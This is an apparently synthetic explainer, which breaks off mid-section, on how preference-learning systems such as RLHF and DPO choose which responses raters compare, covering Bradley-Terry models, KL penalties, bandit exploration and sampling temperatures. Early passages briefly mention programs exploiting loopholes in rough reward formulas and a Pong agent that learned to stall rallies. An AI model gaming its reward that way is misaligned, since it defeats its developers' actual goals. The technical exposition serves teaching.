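# Randomised exploration and deterministic response selection in AI preference learning

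## How AI systems learn from comparisons

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer the system towards the kind of answer people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, alongside a newer stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

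The selection rule decides which two answers the person sees. A deterministic rule returns the same pair whenever it gets the same candidates, data and fitted models. A randomised rule leaves part of the choice to chance, so that people also see answers not currently rated best. Comparisons are expensive (Lambert puts a small data contract at about $500,000), so it matters what the system learns from each one.

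Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, needs a reward function, which is a formula that scores each outcome. Nobody knows how to write that formula for a good essay or a kind reply, and a formula that only roughly matches the goal leaves loopholes for the program to exploit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists both problems among the reasons for learning the goal from people instead. People can give feedback as scores or as comparisons, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that consistent comparisons were much easier for people to give than consistent scores.

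### One prompt through the loop

Suppose the prompt (the input to the language model) is a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Given the same prompt twice, it will probably write two different explanations. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

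*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the loop. The policy writes sixteen candidate explanations. In the simplest version of the paper's online method, the program draws two of them at random and a rater picks one. The program then adjusts a reward model, which gives every response a single number called its reward, so that the winner's reward rises relative to the loser's. Next, it adjusts the policy to make responses with higher rewards more probable and the others less so. It processes 64 prompts at a time, then repeats these steps on the next 64 with a slightly different policy.

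The rater in these experiments was a program built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and trained on human feedback. In other work, the raters are people, either paid annotators or ordinary chatbot users who are occasionally shown two answers side by side. Some early projects let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the training still reduced each mark to a win or loss.

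### From choices to rewards

A reward model has to turn scores into predictions about choices, since choices are the only evidence it gets. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

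Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 101 and 100, so a reward has meaning only relative to another reward.

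This is only a convenient approximation. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap is large, though real raters often do. Christiano and colleagues addressed the second problem by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. A gap of 1 then gives the higher-scoring response about a 71% chance of being chosen, instead of 73%, and no gap gives it more than a 95% chance.

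To fit the reward model, the program assigns each recorded choice a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the model's parameters to make the total as small as possible. That amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible. If the model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The push on the scores is also larger in the bad case, by a factor of e (about 2.7), so surprising choices move the model more than expected ones. And if 73 raters out of 100 pick A, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 1, which is where the fitted scores should settle.

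### From rewards to a better policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to earn as much reward as it can. This goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling the responses that raters compared. Push the policy far enough and it will find strange text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. The standard remedy is KL regularisation, a penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

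maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

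The problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise: the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns that average into the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log Z, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence can fall no lower than zero, and it gets there only when the two distributions match.

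Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy produces the dull one 80% of the time and the good one 20% of the time, and the good one has a reward 1 point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the odds of the good response grow by a factor of e, and its probability rises from 20% to 40%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. So a weak penalty makes the policy nearly deterministic, while a strong one keeps it close to the reference policy. Any response that the reference policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

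Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also runs backwards. Solve it for the reward and the result is

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The awkward term, log Z, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

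Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

DPO is simple and takes little compute, and many leading models use it, but it may produce slightly worse results. Lambert interprets published comparisons of the methods as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than methods that train against a reward model, but thinks the data usually matters more than the algorithm. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods without a reward model and found none competitive with their own. DPO still requires someone to collect preference comparisons, and it does not determine which ones to collect.

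### One fixed batch or a running supply

In offline collection, as in the original DPO recipe, the starting policy generates all the pairs, raters label them once, and training uses only that fixed batch. In online collection, the policy generates new pairs as it trains, and the raters' choices from each round are used to train its next version.

Some methods fall in between. Asghari and colleagues define a periodic scheme that gathers 400 batches (25,600 comparisons), trains a new reward model and policy on all the data so far, and then uses the new policy to gather the next 400. Commercial practice is often similar. Lambert describes contracts in which annotators' choices arrive weekly over about six weeks, and he counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

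Collecting comparisons online, while the policy trains, can help because the policy's responses drift away from those it started with. A reward model trained only on the early responses must then score text unlike anything in its data. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017, when they trained programs to play Atari games using choices between short video clips made by people or simulated raters. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, repeating the same rally indefinitely.

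Language-model experiments by Asghari and colleagues, which covered up to 200,000 prompts, support the same conclusion. The periodic and online methods did much better than the offline one for the same number of choices. However, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and the team had to add a small positive constant to every training signal to prevent this. Another limitation is that the simulated raters never tire or change their minds about what they value.

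### Exploration, uncertainty and regret

Collecting comparisons online raises the old dilemma of exploration versus exploitation. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) defines exploration as trying new actions and exploitation as choosing actions already known to give high rewards. A chatbot that always shows the two responses with the highest predicted reward is exploiting. Its users see decent answers, but they may never see a better style of answer that the reward model underrates.

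Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on why the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance either way for two pairs of responses. A thousand people have compared the first pair and split evenly, so the uncertainty is rater noise: people disagree or answer carelessly, and another vote will change nothing. Nobody has compared anything similar to the second pair, so the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce uncertainty about the true rewards. A single reward model outputs 50% in both cases, so its output can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

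A posterior distribution can distinguish them, because it gives the probability of each possible reward function given the choices seen so far. Suppose A is either 1 point better than B or 1 point worse, and both are equally likely at first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each win for A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, and each win for B divides them by e. The probability that A is better is therefore 73% after one win for A, 95% after three straight wins, and 73% after two wins and a loss.

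Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. They often use an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random values or train on different samples of the data. The models' predictions differ most where the data leaves the answer uncertain. Christiano and colleagues mostly used three reward models. Asghari and colleagues use a hundred small networks on top of one shared language model, which adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Their set-up separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The noise comes from the simulated rater, which chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, while the spread of predictions across the hundred networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Such a spread may not match the true posterior closely, and Christiano and colleagues called their own version a crude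 approximation.

Theorists study this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best while paying for every pull. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that fits preference learning, the contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner receives a context (the prompt) and picks two actions (the responses). The environment (the rater) returns only which one won, and the result is random, with a probability that the learner does not know. The response to one prompt does not normally affect which prompt comes next, so the problem is simpler than most of reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation that follows.

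Regret measures how much reward the learner gives up by not knowing the answer in advance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Liu and colleagues write the regret of one round as

regret = r(best response) − [r(first response shown) + r(second response shown)] / 2.

If the best response has a reward of 3 and the rater sees responses with rewards of 3 and 1, the regret is 1. Showing the best response twice reduces the regret to zero. But comparing two identical responses provides no information, so a learner that does this too early may settle permanently on the wrong response. Cumulative regret is the sum of the regret over all rounds, so it includes every poor answer shown during learning, while simple regret measures only the shortfall of the final policy.

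### Where the ideas came from

The randomised approach goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, who asked how to choose between two treatments of unknown merit while evidence was still coming in. His idea, now known as Thompson sampling, was essentially to select each option with the same probability that it is the best. Liu and colleagues credit the later dueling bandits framework to papers by Yue and co-authors in 2012 and Dudík and co-authors in 2015. The 2015 paper also covered cases where no single option beats all the others.

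Reinforcement learning from preferences developed separately. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks. With 700 human comparisons per task, their method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. They also used 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2019, and Lambert finds that much of today's vocabulary, including "reward model" and "KL penalty", was already used in that year's work.

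The 2017 system also selected which pairs of clips to show people. It drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the ones on which its reward models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues compared this with picking pairs at random, which did better on some tasks.

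## Random and deterministic ways to choose responses

A preference-learning system can be random in three places. The language model may generate candidate responses at random, the program may select two of them at random, and the rater may answer differently from one occasion to the next. Most systems are random in at least one of these places and deterministic in another.

### Candidates, selection and answers

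Language models usually draw each token at random, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same response. When Asghari and colleagues collect comparisons, they draw each token from only the five most probable, in proportion to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, all sixteen candidate responses to a prompt would be identical and the rater would have nothing to compare.

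Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs. The simpler online method draws one pair at random. For every pair, the version that uses uncertainty calculates how much the predicted choice probability varies across its hundred small networks, and it shows the pair with the largest variance. This step is deterministic because the same candidates and networks always give the same pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a comparison of selection methods for online DPO, varies only this step. Both of its strategies sample candidates from the current policy, but one picks pairs uniformly at random while the other ranks them by a score and takes the top few.

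The third source of randomness is the rater's answer. A real or simulated rater may pick a different winner when shown the same pair again. No selection rule can remove this noise, and only some rules recover from a misleading answer.

A random choice can still be repeatable. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampled text repeatable. A selection rule with a fixed seed still counts as random, since another seed would give another pair from the same candidates, data and fitted models.

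A deterministic rule can also give varying results. In an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was variation in server load, which changes how many requests the server processes in each batch. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model selects. When the team fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. This kind of variation is an unintended effect of the hardware, so it is not a reliable source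 of exploration.

### Sorting the common rules

The table below sorts the main rules by what happens at the first two places. The rater's answer can be noisy under any of these rules.

| Rule | Generating candidates | Selecting among them | Uses epistemic uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Deterministic | Nothing to select | No |
| Passive sampling | Random | None: the rater sees the two responses drawn | No |
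| Best-of-N | Random | Deterministic: highest predicted reward | No |
| Uniform random pair | Random | Random: every pair equally likely | No |
| Upper-confidence selection | Usually random | Deterministic: highest plausible reward | Yes |
| Variance-maximising selection | Usually random | Deterministic: pair with the most disagreement | Yes |
| Thompson sampling | Usually random | Random: best response under a randomly drawn reward function | Yes |

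Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It normally selects an answer to give rather than a pair to compare. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a substitute for training the policy that takes less compute. Raising N moves the answers towards higher reward and further from the original model, so changing N has roughly the same effect as changing the strength of the KL penalty.

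The label "random" can mislead because it can describe how a baseline chooses responses or how it chooses training pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests best-of-N with eight candidates and measures the gain over picking one of the eight at random. It also has a baseline called Random Sampling, which trains a reward model on randomly chosen pairs. A system trained on random pairs can still answer by deterministic best-of-N, so beating one of these baselines doesn't show that a method would beat the other.

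Upper-confidence selection adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) extended the idea to pairs by using optimistic estimates of win probabilities to find a potential champion, then choosing its opponent by upper confidence bounds. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses a simpler version that first picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then the one with the highest upper bound. This compares the response currently estimated to be best with one that might be better.

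Some implementations don't fit the table exactly. Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate the variance for their version of variance-maximising selection from a random sample of plausible reward functions, so a different sample could change the selected pair. The version with a hundred networks avoids this by using all of them every time.

### Randomness is not exploration

A rule for choosing responses explores if it selects ones whose value is still uncertain, even when others currently look better. It can do this without being random, though people often confuse exploration with randomness.

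*OLIVIA* (2026), a method for AI agents that learn which action to take while they are in use, explores deterministically. It always takes the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty bonus. The bonus is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in similar situations, and it shrinks as results come in. The paper contrasts this with ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally picks an action at random, even one that the data has already shown to be bad. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some existing optimistic methods, which also favour uncertain options, can still explore inefficiently.

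Passive sampling shows that a random rule may explore very badly. It relies entirely on the policy's own randomness, and a policy is random mostly among things it already tends to write. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, made this precise for online DPO with just two possible responses. They proved that there is a starting policy from which the method has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best policy (by at least 1/8, counting both reward and KL penalty) throughout the first

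½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds. With a penalty weight of β = 0.02, that is about 260 rounds. With β = 0.01, it is about 134,000. The starting policy in the proof hardly ever writes the better response, and the program can't learn from a response that nobody has seen. A weak penalty would allow the trained policy to move a long way towards that response, so the loss from missing it is large. This is a worst case, and a starting policy that writes good responses fairly often will not suffer from it.

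A selection rule can't fully solve this problem, because it can only pick from the candidates the model generates. If the model writes the best response 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates includes it about 15% of the time. A set of 100, the size Dwaracherla and colleagues use, includes it about 63% of the time.

### How one unlucky answer can hide the best response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. All three are available in every round, so the only concerns are the selection rule and the raters. The program estimates each response's quality as the share of its comparisons it has won.

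The first comparison is between A and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C loses to A with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. Suppose C loses and B then beats A. A has now won one of two comparisons, B one of one, and C none of one.

A rule that always compares the two highest estimates now shows A and B. Each of them already has a win, so their shares can never fall to zero, while C's share stays at zero because the rule never shows it again. The program goes on comparing A with B for ever. It will eventually be very confident that B beats A 55% of the time, which is correct, and it will recommend B. All this extra data is useless for discovering C. (If B had lost to A, B and C would have tied at zero. A program that breaks ties alphabetically would still have chosen B, so for such a program the first 27% accident is enough.)

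Each comparison of A and B has a regret of 0.9, since the best reward is 1 and the rewards of A and B average 0.1. The final recommendation, B, has a regret of 0.8 on every answer.

If the program instead chooses pairs uniformly at random, C appears in two of the three possible pairs, so the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. C beats A 73% of the time and B 69% of the time, so its share of wins settles near 71%, against 43% for B and 36% for A. The program finds the best response but never uses that result while collecting data. It keeps comparing A with B a third of the time, and its average regret stays at 0.6 per comparison.

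An upper-confidence rule can be just as deterministic as the rule that got stuck. Let it show the two responses with the highest values of

share of comparisons won + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current comparison and n is how often the program has shown that response. At the third comparison the values are 1.24 for A, 2.05 for B and 1.05 for C, so the rater sees A and B again. If B wins, A's value drops to 1.01 while C's rises to 1.18, and C returns for the fourth comparison. If A wins, C has to wait one more round, and it then returns whichever of the other two wins. The raters' choices can't keep C out beyond the fifth comparison.

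C might lose again, but it will always get another chance. As long as the program leaves C out, its n stays fixed while ln t keeps growing, so its bonus grows without limit. The bonuses of A and B shrink towards zero because the program shows them every time. Once C leads, the program usually pairs it with A or B, at a regret of 0.5 or 0.4. Other rules that represent uncertainty would also lead the program to show C again. Thompson sampling would do so because one loss leaves C a fair chance of ranking first in a random draw, and variance-maximising selection would do so because plausible reward functions still give C different scores.

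The stuck program is a version of a standard example in bandit theory. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when a program that only exploits gets stuck like this. The cause is what they call a decoy, an alternative set of rewards that makes a worse option look best and agrees with the truth about that option. In the example, rewards of 0, 0.2 and −1 form a decoy. They correctly predict every comparison of A and B, so the program never sees evidence against them. If a decoy exists and the program starts with one trial of each option, it has some chance of choosing the decoy option forever, although that chance may be tiny. If no decoy exists, exploitation alone succeeds. For instance, it works for two slot machines whose average payouts add up to a known total, because learning one average also reveals the other.

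Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, cite earlier proofs that these failures remain substantially likely even with many initial samples and persist under a modest amount of optimism. They also study users who each try a few options for their own benefit and pass on the results. In their two-option model, the users as a group can still permanently abandon the better option.

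The three-response example exaggerates by treating the responses as unrelated. A real reward model shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so comparisons on other prompts might teach it to give higher scores to whatever makes C good. Slivkins and colleagues find that exploitation alone can succeed in simple linear models if the contexts are varied enough, but can fail if they are not. Chatbot prompts are varied, but a neural reward model is not a simple linear one, so this finding is reason for only some optimism.

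### Two confusing terms

"Greedy" has two meanings in this field. In text generation, it means choosing the most probable token every time. In learning theory, it means acting on the current estimate as though it were correct, with no bonus for uncertainty. In an ordinary bandit problem, that means choosing the single option with the highest estimate, as the stuck program above does.

In preference learning with a KL penalty, a program that treats its estimate as correct still samples its responses at random, because the solution to the penalised objective is a probability distribution. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method greedy because it uses the estimate "as is". The method randomly draws one response from the newly optimised policy and the other from the reference policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy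 Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) states that greedy here does not mean "selecting responses deterministically".

The difference matters for C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, a response's probability is always at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy, whatever the estimated rewards. If the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, C therefore has a probability of at least 12% when β = 1, whatever the first rater said. When β = 0.1, this minimum falls to about 1.5 in 100,000. So a proof that "greedy" preference learning works does not show that always comparing the top two responses works.

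"Randomised response" is a survey technique that Warner invented in 1965 for sensitive questions. The "response" is a person's answer to the survey, so the term doesn't refer to a way of choosing responses. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes how the technique gives people plausible deniability. A random device sometimes changes the answer, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the overall proportions.

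In preference learning, the technique protects raters by sometimes reversing their recorded choices. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, reverse each choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ε)),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the program reverses 27% of choices. The reward model can allow for this because it knows the probability of a reversal, but the data becomes less informative. By the paper's formula, 10,000 protected comparisons are then worth about 2,100 ordinary ones. At ε = 3, they are worth about 8,200.

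This extra randomness enters at the third place, after the rater has seen the pair, so it does not make neglected responses more likely to be compared. The online method in the same paper still needs a separate optimistic rule to explore. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) applies randomised response even later, after a deterministic step has combined several people's answers into one label.

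### Random while learning, deterministic afterwards

Exploration helps only later, when the program uses what it has learned. Showing an uncertain response therefore has no benefit once training has finished and nobody records the results. Suppose the trained policy for the three-response prompt writes C 70% of the time, B 20% and A 10%. Its average reward is 0.74, while a system that always answered with C would get 1.

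Researchers often switch between random and deterministic selection for this reason. Asghari and colleagues collect comparisons by sampling each token from the five most probable, because they say varied responses make a person's choice between them informative. They then evaluate both the trained model and the baseline with greedy decoding. Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluate by generating candidates randomly, then selecting one deterministically with best-of-N. Both teams also remove randomness from the simulated rater's answers by averaging its preference probabilities instead of drawing winners. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that drawing winners would take more queries to give a stable result.

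Separating the two modes also changes how success is measured. Kang proposes measuring temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by giving the response that the reward model ranks highest, ignoring the random responses used to collect data. In a simulation with six possible responses, this regret fell to almost zero well before the hundredth comparison, while the program was still sampling at random. Kang chose a favourable problem for the simulation, in which the best response always led the next best by a clear margin. If the top responses were nearly tied, the model would take longer to reliably rank the best one first, but choosing the wrong one would also lose less reward.

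Deterministic responses have practical advantages in deployment. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can be wasteful or risky for the current user, since its benefits mostly go to future users, and that it makes a system harder to build. *OLIVIA* prefers an uncertainty bonus to Thompson sampling partly because random choices can make faults harder to diagnose. Many deployed systems still sample their responses. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of ChatGPT, which may answer the same question differently each time. A system that keeps learning from its users after release also has to explore, so some users will see responses that it does not currently rate best.

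## Sampling by temperature and by predicted reward

The simplest selection rules use randomness without estimating uncertainty. Some rely entirely on random sampling from the language model, while others also use a reward model's scores.

### Drawing one token at a time

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score ℓ. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how the scores become probabilities:

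P(token i) = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Suppose an explanation of the blue sky begins "Sunlight is made of", and at T = 1 the next token is "many" with probability 60%, "all" with 30% and "lots" with 10%. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Setting T to 2 takes square roots, which gives 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the leading token's share approaches 100%, so software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

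High temperatures can make nonsense likely, because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense in any given place. If one good alternative has a probability of 0.1% and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share another 1% equally, raising T from 1 to 1.5 lifts the good alternative to 0.5% and the nonsensical tokens to 50% in total. Top-k sampling prevents this by keeping only the k most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities. In the sunlight example, k = 2 removes "lots" and gives the other two tokens probabilities of 67% and 33%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

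Developers often combine these settings. *IndoPref* (2025), which tests how well models predict Indonesian speakers' preferences, uses a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Some commercial models don't let developers set the temperature. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro run at a fixed default.

A little randomness at each token is enough to produce different texts. If one token has a 90% chance and another 10% at every step, two draws agree on a given token 82% of the time, and two fifty-token responses match completely about once in 20,000 pairs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a complete match to about 30%.

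Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so two greedy responses to the same prompt are identical, apart from differences caused by hardware rounding, and a rater has nothing to compare. DPO would get no training signal from such a pair either, because the two log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69) however the policy changes.

### Passive sampling and pools of models

Passive sampling draws both responses from the policy and ignores the reward model. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, the program draws one response, then keeps drawing a second until it differs from the first, so with greedy decoding the loop would never end. They described passive sampling as typical of RLHF systems in 2024, and researchers still use it. For online DPO, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) generates two responses per prompt from the current policy. *Less Data, Better Alignment*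 (2026) draws four at a temperature of 0.8 and scores them all. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also avoids selecting a pair, because its reward model compares every pair of sampled responses to a prompt, which is practical when the rater is a program.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected new comparisons with its latest models before each round of training, so that the reward model's data kept up with the policy. To get more varied responses, it took the two for each prompt from different variants of the model and varied the temperature.

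Other datasets take their responses from many unrelated models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five people compared the answers. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons. UltraFeedback, an older dataset, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each from another pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored the responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) still trains on UltraFeedback.

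A larger or newer pool of models does not guarantee useful differences between responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that updating the pool and the automated judge barely changed the trained model's average benchmark score (55.4, against 55.5 with the old data). The paper suggests this may be because the new models were all so good that their responses no longer differed much in quality. Including responses from weaker models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

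The same team also built pairs without a judge. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. These pairs alone gave an average of 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compares each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Its previous method compared the policy's responses with one another. In both recipes, the developers choose in advance where the contrast between responses comes from, which leaves less of it to chance.

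### Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann selection

Epsilon-greedy selection follows the predicted rewards except for an occasional random choice. One version for pairs works like this:

1. Draw N candidates from the policy and score each with the reward model.
2. With probability 1 − ε, show the two candidates with the highest scores.
3. Otherwise, show two candidates drawn uniformly at random.

With 16 candidates and ε = 0.1, each candidate outside the top two appears in 1.25% of comparisons. The third-best candidate has the same chance of appearing as the worst, which seems wasteful.

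Boltzmann selection makes the chance depend smoothly on the score. Dwaracherla and colleagues use this algorithm:

1. Draw N candidates from the policy and score each with the reward model.
2. Give each candidate a weight of exp(r/τ), where r is its predicted reward.
3. Draw one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, then draw a second from the rest in the same way.

The number τ is also called a temperature, but it acts on whole responses, after the model has written them. The table covers three candidates, X, Y and Z, with predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0. It gives the chance that the program draws each one first and the chance that the rater sees each pair.

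| τ | X first | Y first | Z first | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 33.2% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |

At τ = 10, the three pairs are almost equally likely. As τ grows without limit, the scores stop affecting the choice and the program picks two of the policy's samples at random, which is passive sampling. As τ approaches zero, the rater always sees the two highest-scoring candidates (if there are no ties), and the selection becomes deterministic once the candidates have been generated.

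Boltzmann selection imitates a round of KL-regularised training without changing the model. The program samples candidates from the current policy and weights them by exp(r/τ), the same factor that appears in the solution to the KL-regularised objective when the penalty weight β equals τ. With many candidates, the first draw therefore behaves almost like a sample from the best policy for that objective, with the current policy as the reference.

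Choosing τ is awkward because only the ratio r/τ matters. If the gaps between scores double as the reward model trains, the effect is the same as halving τ. As the gaps grow, a rule with a fixed τ therefore gradually becomes more deterministic, even if no one intended it.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also considered a separate temperature for each draw, so that the first response could be the top-rated one and the second almost random, but this did not improve performance. Plain Boltzmann selection performed best among the many rules they tried that use a single reward estimate, but Thompson sampling, which uses uncertainty, performed better.

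### Equal scores, unequal evidence

A weakness of all these rules is that the amount of randomness does not depend on what the program already knows. If raters have compared one candidate 1,000 times and another never, but both have the same predicted reward, Boltzmann selection gives them the same chance at every value of τ. Epsilon-greedy selection does too, unless the program has to break a tie for a place in the top two.

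Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. Suppose Z in the table has a true reward of 3, and its predicted reward of 0 is wrong because the model has no data on similar responses. At τ = 0.2, raters see Z in 0.7% of comparisons. At τ = 10, they see it in 62%, but they would see it just as often if a thousand comparisons had already shown it to be bad. A high temperature uses comparisons on every low-scoring response, whether or not its score is uncertain.

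Programs can lower ε or τ as data accumulates. This saves comparisons on familiar prompts, but it also reduces exploration on kinds of prompts that first appear late in training. Passive sampling also doesn't account for how much data has been collected on a response. A response that the policy writes 1% of the time appears in about 2% of passive pairs, whether raters have judged it a thousand times or never. Training changes these probabilities in response to predicted reward, without targeting gaps in the data.

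### Training makes the candidates more alike

The policy's own randomness also shrinks during training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. They measured how much the responses differed in meaning by using a separate model to turn each response into a vector and averaging the distances between the vectors.

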